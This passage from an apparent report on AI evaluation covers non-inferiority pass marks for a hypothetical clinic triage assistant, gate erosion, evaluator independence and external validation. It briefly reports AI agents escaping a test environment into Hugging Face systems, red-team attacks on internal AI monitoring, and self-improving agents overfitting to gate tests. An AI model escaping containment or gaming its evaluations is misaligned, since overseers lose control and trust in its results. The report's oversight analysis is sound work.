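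The margin can also stop making sense if the comparator performs differently than expected. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes ISAR-SAFE, a heart-treatment trial in which patients on the standard treatment had far fewer bad outcomes than planned. The new treatment met its margin, but the data were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not conclude that it was non-inferior. The clinics would face the same problem if the nurse line missed only 1% of urgent cases, because a 2-point margin would then allow the assistant to miss three times as many.

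Changing the margin after seeing the data raises the chance of a false pass. Quartagno and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what the margin would be at each possible comparator rate. One of their formulas keeps the difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two rates constant. If the clinics accepted a rate of 6% when they expected a comparator rate of 4%, the formula would allow about 2.1% for a comparator rate of 1% and 10.7% for one of 8%. A short table of agreed margins would serve the same purpose and be easier to explain to a clinic board. The evaluator would need to allow for the slightly higher risk of a false pass that comes from using the data to select the margin.

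Margins can also add up. If each release may be 1 percentage point worse than the one before, five releases could raise the miss rate from 4% to 9% even though each one passed. Schumi and Wittes call this "technocreep" in medical devices. The clinics can prevent it by comparing every release with the original nurse line, or with its recorded miss rate if the line has closed.

### How many urgent cases the test needs

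The clinics first choose how often they are willing to be wrong. Here they accept a 2.5% chance of passing an assistant that is truly 1 point worse, and a 10% chance of failing one that is exactly as good as the nurses. Statisticians call these a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and a power of 90%. The number of cases then follows in four steps:

1. Suppose each group has n urgent cases, and both services truly miss a share p of them. The measured difference between the groups will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n).
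2. To pass, the measured difference plus 1.960 standard errors must be smaller than the margin, d. This keeps false passes to 2.5%.
3. If the two services are equal, the measured difference will be below 1.282 standard errors 90% of the time. The margin must therefore equal at least 1.960 + 1.282 = 3.242 standard errors.
4. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives n = 10.51 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d².

With p = 0.04 and d = 0.01, the formula gives about 8,070 urgent cases per group. It also matches the 400 patients per group that Quartagno and colleagues give for a 5% risk and a 5-point margin at the same error rates.

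Only urgent cases count towards this total. If one contact in ten is urgent, the clinics need ten times as many contacts.

| Margin | Highest miss rate tolerated | Urgent cases per group | Contacts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 4.8% | 12,600 | 126,000 |
| 1 point | 5% | 8,070 | 80,700 |
| 2 points | 6% | 2,020 | 20,200 |
| 8 points | 12% | 130 | 1,300 |

*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* warns that the formula, an approximation, works badly for rates close to 0% or 100%. With 8,070 cases, the clinics would expect about 323 misses per group, which is enough for the approximation. In the last row they would expect about five, so they should use an exact method instead.

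At 100,000 contacts a year, a trial with a 1-point margin would take about 19 months, and one with a 2-point margin about five. Recruiting more clinics is a better way to save time than choosing the wider margin. The evaluator could also test the assistant on recorded calls chosen because they were urgent. This avoids the tenfold multiplication but doesn't show how patients behave when they use the assistant themselves.

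If the assistant is better than the nurses, the clinics need fewer cases. If its true miss rate is 3%, about 1,770 urgent cases per group would give it a 90% chance of meeting the 1-point margin. But if the vendor was too optimistic and the assistant is only as good as the nurses, it would pass a trial of that size only about a third of the time.

Kelly and colleagues want new claims about AI to meet a two-sided significance threshold of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. That would raise the required sample size from 8,070 to about 12,800. They allow less strict thresholds for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, so the clinics could reasonably keep the 5% threshold.

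If each group has 8,070 cases and the nurses miss 323, the assistant would pass with 353 misses and fail with 354. A fail would mean that the trial hasn't ruled out the assistant being more than 1 percentage point worse than the nurses, not that the trial has proved it. The clinics should still refuse to make the assistant the default, because otherwise a vendor would benefit from running a small, uninformative trial.

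They should also guard against sloppy trials, which make non-inferiority easier to show. Suppose the assistant truly misses 2 points more than the nurses, but half the patients assigned to it phone a nurse anyway. The measured difference would shrink to about 1 point. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that even unsystematic flaws can make a false pass more likely. The clinics could require the assistant to pass twice, once counting everyone assigned to it and once counting only those who used it.

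### What erodes a pass mark

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes a false pass more likely, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to produce one. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, measured this effect by simulating a gate on robot-control software. The simulation compared two equally good versions, checked the results after every 100 attempts up to 1,200, and promoted the new version as soon as an ordinary statistical test favoured it. It wrongly promoted the new version 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

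The simplest remedy is to check the results only once, at the planned end. Evaluators who want to stop early can use tests designed for repeated checking. Two such tests kept false promotions below 1% in Yu's simulation, but they relied on running both versions from the same starting conditions. When conditions could affect one version and not the other, one test's error rate rose to between 12% and 50%. The nurse line and the assistant would see different patients, so the clinics would need a method designed for separate groups. The clinics can safely stop early if the assistant is doing harm, because stopping for that reason never produces a pass.

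Allowing resubmission makes it more likely that a worse system will pass by chance. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes an automated gate for software agents that has a 10% chance of passing a version that is truly 1.5 points worse, and that allows a second attempt with a new candidate. If both candidates were that much worse and the errors were independent, there would be a 19% chance that one would pass. A vendor that submitted ten releases to the clinics, each truly 1 point worse than the nurses, would have a 22% chance of at least one pass, even if every trial were run perfectly.

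A more serious problem arises when developers use the gate's own test to choose between versions. The highest-scoring version is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to be too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the effect for a change that makes a system 1 point worse, when the test's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer accepts the change only when it appears to help, the accepted score will be 1.53 points too high on average, and the change will look like an improvement of about half a point. In Yu's own robot project, a version recorded at 63% success succeeded only 56.5% of the time over 1,200 attempts.

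Developers can also end up fitting a system to the test. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an AI agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. As the agent tried 34 candidate methods, the error on the models used for selection fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a model kept out of the search rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Without that model, the agent would have appeared to solve the problem.

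The chosen version can be worse than the one it replaces. In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, Wang (2026) found that a shopping agent gained 0.0064 on the gate's own tasks but lost 0.0486 on separate tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang used only 20 attempts to judge each candidate and two runs per condition, so the exact figures could easily be noise. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a larger drop in a genomics project, where one run's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as an agent kept improving its score on a smaller test. In the same study, simply picking the top scorer from a larger pool could also give a worse result, but only when the pool contained faulty candidates that did well on the smaller test.

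The clinics should have the evaluator keep the final test cases secret and give vendors a separate set for development. After a failed attempt, the vendor should learn the result and the general type of error, but not see the cases. Each new attempt should use new cases, and the final report should list every attempt. Even secret cases can overstate performance if they resemble the development set too closely. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found apparent gains on unseen test questions that came from quirks shared by all the question sets.

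### Harms that nobody wrote down

Critics of fixed criteria can fairly say the worst harm may be one nobody thought to measure. The clinic assistant could meet both its limits and still reassure patients so convincingly that they don't call back when they get worse. Kelly and colleagues recommend listing possible harms and failure modes in advance, and collecting interviews and chat logs alongside numbers. That would catch more problems, but a list can't include harms nobody has imagined, and interviews can't affect the decision if the rule uses only the miss rate.

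The clinics should keep the pass mark but treat it as necessary rather than sufficient. Relying on judgement alone can also let a system through, as it did when OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. Drug regulation already works this way. EMA's draft states that meeting the margin does not automatically lead to a favourable decision. Konrad and colleagues propose the same for AI. Under their scheme, a pass only allows the responsible institution to consider a system, failure on any required part blocks it, and reviewers who disagree can record their reasons.

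The clinics can write this in as a qualitative veto:

- Two clinicians and a patient representative, none of whom works for the vendor or the purchasing team, read 500 randomly chosen conversations and every complaint before the decision.
- Any two of them can block admission by describing a harm to patients in writing and citing at least three conversations that show it.
- Any one of them can delay the decision by two weeks to look for examples.
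- The block ends when the panel has set a limit for the new harm and the evaluator has shown, on new conversations, that the assistant stays within it.
- The panel cannot admit an assistant that failed the pass mark, and the final report includes any dissent.

The two-week delay is for cases like GPT-4o, where testers sensed that something was off but had no measurement to support them. Because the panel can block a system but can't pass one that failed, the veto never increases the chance of a false pass. But it can keep out a good system, and a panel that dislikes AI could abuse it. Requiring the panel to give written reasons, real examples and the conditions for lifting the block limits that risk. The reading will also miss rare problems. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 100 would almost certainly turn up among the 500, but one that occurs in one in 1,000 would have only about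 a 39% chance of appearing.

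## Choosing an outside evaluator and setting its terms

The clinics have a claim, a pass mark and a veto, but they still need someone to run the trial. The vendor may offer to arrange it, or may already have a report from an outside firm. The value of such a report depends on who chose and paid the firm, what it could see, who controlled its methods, who could remove findings from the report, and what the firm stood to lose by reporting bad news. Economists have tested the effects of selection and payment in a large randomized experiment. The evidence on the other terms is weaker, but the agreements that AI companies made with evaluators in late 2026 show where disputes arise.

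### Who selects and pays

The experiment dealt with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a different system for two years:

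- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest only under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

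The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat checks. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of medical advice. But that probably makes the result more worrying for AI, because an evaluator who has to make judgements can favour the client without falsifying anything.

A vendor can also benefit from choosing its evaluator, even if all the candidates are honest. Suppose five firms' measurements of the clinic assistant's miss rate would have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the vendor gets a rough reading from all five and hires the firm with the lowest result, the published miss rate will be about 1.2 points too low on average, which is more than the clinics' margin of 1 point.

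The clinics should therefore choose the evaluator themselves and have a second clinician re-read a random sample of the cases. Suppose the assistant missed 370 of its 8,070 urgent cases and the most it could miss and still pass was 353. An evaluator who wanted to please the vendor would have to hide 17 misses. Re-reading 5% of the cases, or about 400, would give a 58% chance of coming across at least one altered verdict. Re-reading 20%, or about 1,600, would raise the chance to 98%. A few odd verdicts could be honest disagreements, so the checks work mainly as a deterrent, and the clinics should announce them in advance.

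Frontier AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its programme with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank doesn't pick its examiners, so the comparison fails on the point that mattered most in Gujarat. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect.

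### Other ways to fund an evaluator

Having the developer pay the evaluator is the simplest arrangement and has the worst history. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million more for other work, while Enron was hiding debts that soon bankrupted it. A fixed fee, paid whatever the findings, removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but the evaluator may still favor the developer in the hope of being hired again.

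Developers could instead pay into a shared fund. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for one, called the AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together its founding members and provide the first money. Evaluators would then depend less on any single company for funding. This would not help much if the companies also controlled who received the money, so the fund would need a board that they don't appoint.

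Donors fund some of the best-known evaluation work. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its own updates. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its assessments, though AI companies give it model access and tokens (the units in which they meter use). Donations avoid a direct fee but can create other conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum depend on foundations and billionaires with ties to the AI industry, and on staff who move between the two. Such links don't show that any finding was wrong, but readers should know when a donor owns shares in an AI company, because that donor has a stake in the result.

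Adopters can also pay for the evaluation. Forty small clinics could not each afford a trial with thousands of urgent cases, but they could share the cost of one if they agreed on the claim and the configuration to test. This seems the best option for ordinary products, since the people paying are the ones who suffer if the result is wrong. However, a purchasing team that has already announced the new system may want a pass as much as the vendor does, so the evaluator should report to the clinics' board, not to that team.

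### What AEF-1 checks

The main standard for these conflicts in AI is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Among other conditions, the company whose system is being tested must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the early adopters.

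Bak-Coleman (2026) goes through the checklist clause by clause in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and identifies its gaps. One question is whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

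AEF-1 also bars the company under test from controlling the assessor, but it does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake a competitor still holds, but that stake would not disqualify it.

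These criticisms are mostly right, and some of the gaps are easy to close with a look-back period and a question about job offers. The general duty to disclose conflicts might already cover some of them, but a checklist is most useful when it doesn't rely on people noticing their own conflicts. A strict ban on recent lab employees, though, would exclude most of the people who know how these models work. American heart-disease guideline panels use a reasonable compromise in which an expert with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator of AI systems could let a former OpenAI engineer explain the monitoring system and leave the verdict to colleagues.

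### How much the evaluator can see

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the system inputs and read its outputs, like an ordinary user. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for white-box access because an auditor should establish why a model behaves as it does, as well as what it does. A model might refuse a dangerous request because it has learned to refuse such requests in general or because it has learned the wording of common tests, and the outputs could look identical in both cases.

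Researchers proposed a scale of three access levels in January 2026:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model.
- AL2 is grey-box access, which reaches part of the way into the model, with substantial information.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It likely allows the most accurate risk assessment, and the researchers suggest it for models that are a step change in capability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the result.

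The AI Assurance Levels, a separate scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system, and AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. According to the security consultancy RockCyber, the scale's designers treat AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet, so today's audits have to assume some honesty from the company.

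Even very small teams can find new vulnerabilities when they have deep access. According to METR's updates, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Both exercises required access that a public chat window doesn't provide.

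White-box access wouldn't help the clinics much, because their claim is about missed urgent cases. Their evaluator needs the exact configuration that patients will use, complete logs, notice of any change, and enough time. It should also use an ordinary account, so that the vendor can't give the tests special treatment. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta put on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, was tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

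An evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download. METR lists its assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement. The evaluator can publish without worrying about losing access to the model, but still may not learn how the company trained it or the results of the company's internal tests.

### Who controls the methods

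An evaluator with excellent access can still end up answering a question the developer chose because it was flattering. Medicine has the largest body of evidence on this. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other studies reported that the product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

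Companies might sponsor studies of better products, and the review can't rule that out because nobody assigned sponsors at random. But poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and rather better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A quality checklist would therefore not have revealed the problem. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

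Education shows a similar pattern. Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, analysed about 170 studies of school programmes from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database that screens studies for quality. Studies that developers ran or commissioned found an average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations, while independent studies found a little under 0.2. They also found evidence that this gap wasn't just because developers evaluated better programmes. A school authority that read only developers' studies might therefore expect nearly twice the gain it would get.

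Three mechanisms can produce such gaps without any invented data.

Selective reporting is the best documented of these problems. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared what drug companies had submitted to the FDA about 12 antidepressants with what journals later published. FDA reviewers judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have seen 48 apparently successful trials out of 51, although FDA reviewers had judged only about half of all the trials positive.

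A sponsor can also choose a weak comparator. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs that drug companies had funded, and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of them. Which of two drugs won tended to depend on who had paid for the trial. A sponsor can get that result by, for example, giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose. The vendor of the clinic assistant could similarly weaken the comparison by testing the assistant against the nurse line during a holiday weekend, so the clinics' claim specifies usual staffing and the same weeks.

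Unreported tests are the easiest mechanism to use with software, because each extra attempt takes so little effort. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 2 points too high on average. The voters had no connection with Meta, but Meta still decided which scores the public saw.

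To control its methods, an evaluator has to choose the tasks, the comparator, the scoring and the end date for testing. It also has to keep its tests private. *Position* (2025), a paper on mutual privacy in evaluation, argues that evaluators and model owners need protection from each other. A developer that hosts the model can usually see every question an evaluator sends. It could then train the next version on those questions, even by accident, and the test would lose its value.

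The four agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026 give outsiders very different amounts of control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and within that run it sets its own priorities and chooses its experiments. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own safety evaluations after training are adequate, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses them in release decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Of all the planned work, the 2027 study comes closest to examining a release gate. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards.

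Goodfire's work is harder to call an evaluation. Its researchers will look inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but thinks, fairly, that it looks a lot like contracting. The work may well make the models safer, but someone running a gate shouldn't count it as independent evidence that they are safe.

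### Who may publish, and what the company can cut

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

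Anthropic's talks with some evaluators soon progressed, and on October 15 it announced three tiers of outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the differences. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. The third tier consists of six METR employees.

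The approval rule matters more than the narrow scope. If a company can stop a report, the public sees only the ones it allowed, and the same kind of selective publication made antidepressants look so successful. Anthropic says the rule helps new evaluators learn how its models work, and that it will consider wider rights for SecureBio after the review. Until then, a first-tier report is useful expert advice but does not meet the definition of independent evaluation used here, because the evaluator doesn't fully control its conclusions.

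The table compares the two deepest agreements with the terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026.

| Term | Open letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except customers' and other third parties' sensitive data | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
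| Conversations with staff | Candid, direct and one-to-one | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redactions | Time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can publicly dispute their use | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

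OpenAI's terms drew the most criticism, because Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to, but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right.

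Under one rule at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the logs, it can report the outage. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of lead that staff interviews are meant to produce.

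On November 5, METR published a report on Anthropic, based on work that began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that a public risk report from Anthropic had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Redaction therefore didn't prevent an evaluator with no fee at stake from publishing an unwelcome conclusion while the company was preparing to go public.

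But readers can't check it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR warned that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check but argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That danger is real, but a company could let a second evaluator read the full version in confidence and say whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

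A company can also change a report without removing a finding. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When outside researchers investigated, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of their final report, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions survived, but most people read only the first page of a report, and a change in emphasis can change what appears there. The clinics' contract should let the vendor correct factual errors and comment in an appendix, and leave the rest of the report to the evaluator.

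### What protects evaluators and staff

A company that dislikes a finding can sue the evaluator, close its accounts, stop paying it or leave it out of the next round. At a 2024 workshop, the AI auditor and researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the main barriers auditors face, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers there wanted legal "safe harbors", which are guarantees, by a company or in law, that people who test a system in good faith won't be sued or lose their accounts for it.

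The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering, and a way for evaluators to speak promptly and directly to the company's board. Access to the board would help when the managers who run the programme have something to hide.

Losing future access is harder to guard against, because a company never has to give a reason for not inviting an evaluator back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure. METR can do without fees, but it can't study unreleased models if the developers shut it out. A partial remedy is to agree on several rounds of access at the start and let the evaluator disclose it if the company ends them early. A better one is to have someone else choose the evaluator, such as a regulator or, for ordinary products, the customer. A vendor that wants to sell to the clinics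 then has to give access to whichever evaluator they choose.

Staff also need protection, since they often know which test to ask for. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, WXPR reports. They later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. None of this proves retaliation, but colleagues who saw it happen may now hesitate to report a problem to Apollo. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not give outside evaluators the same protection.

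At the clinics, the nurses who pick up the calls that the assistant got wrong know the most. They should be able to talk to the evaluator without a manager present, and the evaluator should not pass on their names. The clinics should also read the vendor's licence before testing begins, because some software licences forbid customers to publish performance results. They should have any such clause removed before they sign.

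### What independence cannot do

An independent evaluator can run a bad test. NPR quoted Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, as saying that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that going from one model to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variation. If a firm with no ties to the vendor tested the clinic assistant only on multiple-choice questions, even an honest report would be of very little use for the clinics' decision.

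An independent evaluator may still lack the relevant expertise. SecureBio specializes in biology and METR in how AI agents misbehave, but neither would be an obvious choice to judge whether a chest pain needs same-day care. The clinics may need two parties, such as a group of emergency clinicians to judge the cases and a statistician to run the trial. They should be wary of any single firm that offers to evaluate everything.

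An evaluator also can't report information it has no access to. Apollo has agreed to list the questions it couldn't assess, which is good practice, but gaps that an evaluator doesn't know about are more dangerous. If OpenAI's staff discussed a strange result only on Slack, Apollo might never learn that there was something to ask for.

An outsider with the right data can overturn a developer's claim, as hospital researchers did when they tested Epic's model for predicting sepsis. Sometimes a careful reading of the developer's argument is enough. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions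 and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

### Too few evaluators, and the case for internal testing

Few people can do this work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process, and predicted that METR's team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. He has a point about coverage. A small team can answer a few narrow questions well, as the three-week attacks on monitoring systems showed, but readers shouldn't take its silence on everything else as approval.

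A team that spends 20 business days on each evaluation can do about 12 a year. If five developers each made five major updates a year, evaluating every update on a single subject, such as biological weapons, would keep two such teams busy full-time. The developers can afford this, but it is much less realistic for every school and hospital that buys software built on their models. This is the main reason for adopters to share evaluators.

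The shortage strengthens the case for internal evaluation. A developer's own staff can test a model during training, see everything and know which parts of the system worry their colleagues. They can also start the same day, whereas Apollo and OpenAI first had to negotiate over models, periods and questions. In comments to NTIA, a US government agency, some respondents said that internal assessments also create the logs and records that an outside auditor later needs.

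The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that outside assessments complement internal ones by confirming results, adding independent methods and supplying missing expertise. Its members have an interest in keeping most testing in-house, but the division of labour makes sense if outsiders choose what to check. Internal staff could run the full set of tests and write the case for release. The outside evaluator would then repeat a random sample, add tests of its own that the developer hasn't seen, and look for flaws in the case. In Gujarat, too, the independent staff repeated only a sample of the measurements.

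The weakness of internal evaluation is that the company controls what happens to the results. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o, but the company overruled them. An internal team can know more than any outsider and still lack the power to stop a launch or tell the public why it wanted to stop it. Internal evidence may be enough for a low-risk tool, but an outside evaluator should run the trial that decides whether to admit the clinic assistant, and should use the vendor's own tests to help decide what to examine.

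### Questions for an "independently evaluated" claim

A buyer can put these questions to the vendor and the evaluator separately, and compare the answers:

- Who chose the evaluator, and did any candidate share early results before the choice?
- Who paid, and would the fee have been the same after a bad result?
- Which jobs, job offers, investments, donations or family ties have connected the evaluator with the vendor or its competitors in the past four years?
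- Which version and configuration did the evaluator test, and is it the one on sale?
- What access did the evaluator ask for and not get?
- Who picked the tasks, the comparator and the pass mark, and did they register the plan before testing?
- How many evaluations of this product has anyone started, and where are the results of the others?
- Who outside the evaluator's team read the report before publication, and what did they change or remove?
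- Could the evaluator talk to staff alone, and publish what they told it?
- Could the vendor have stopped the report, or cut off future access because of it?
- Has this evaluator ever published an unfavourable finding about a company it works with?
- Does the evaluator have people who know this particular task, and did they test the same claim that the buyer needs to decide on?

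## Testing at new sites and on new populations

Independent evaluators usually test a system somewhere other than the organisation that wants to use it. The clinic assistant may do well in a university town but not in a retirement community. External validation means testing a system on data from outside the places where its developer built it. Two models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, show how much the results can vary.

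### The Epic sepsis models

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built its first sepsis model on data from three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

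Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At one alert threshold in use, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). Patel, Crusco and colleagues later combined results from three studies at 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, 2026). The 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, was entirely below the range Epic reported.

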